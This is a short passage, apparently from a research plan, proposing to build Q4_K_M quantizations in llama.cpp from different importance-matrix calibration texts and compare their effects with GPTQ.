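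The same texts would work for k-quants. The importance-matrix tool in llama.cpp (2025) takes a text file from the user and can optionally read chat markers in it as special tokens. The researcher could make Q4_K_M builds from each sample, plus one without an importance matrix, and run them all in llama.cpp. I expect a smaller effect than with GPTQ, because Q4_K can't fit the calibration text as closely.
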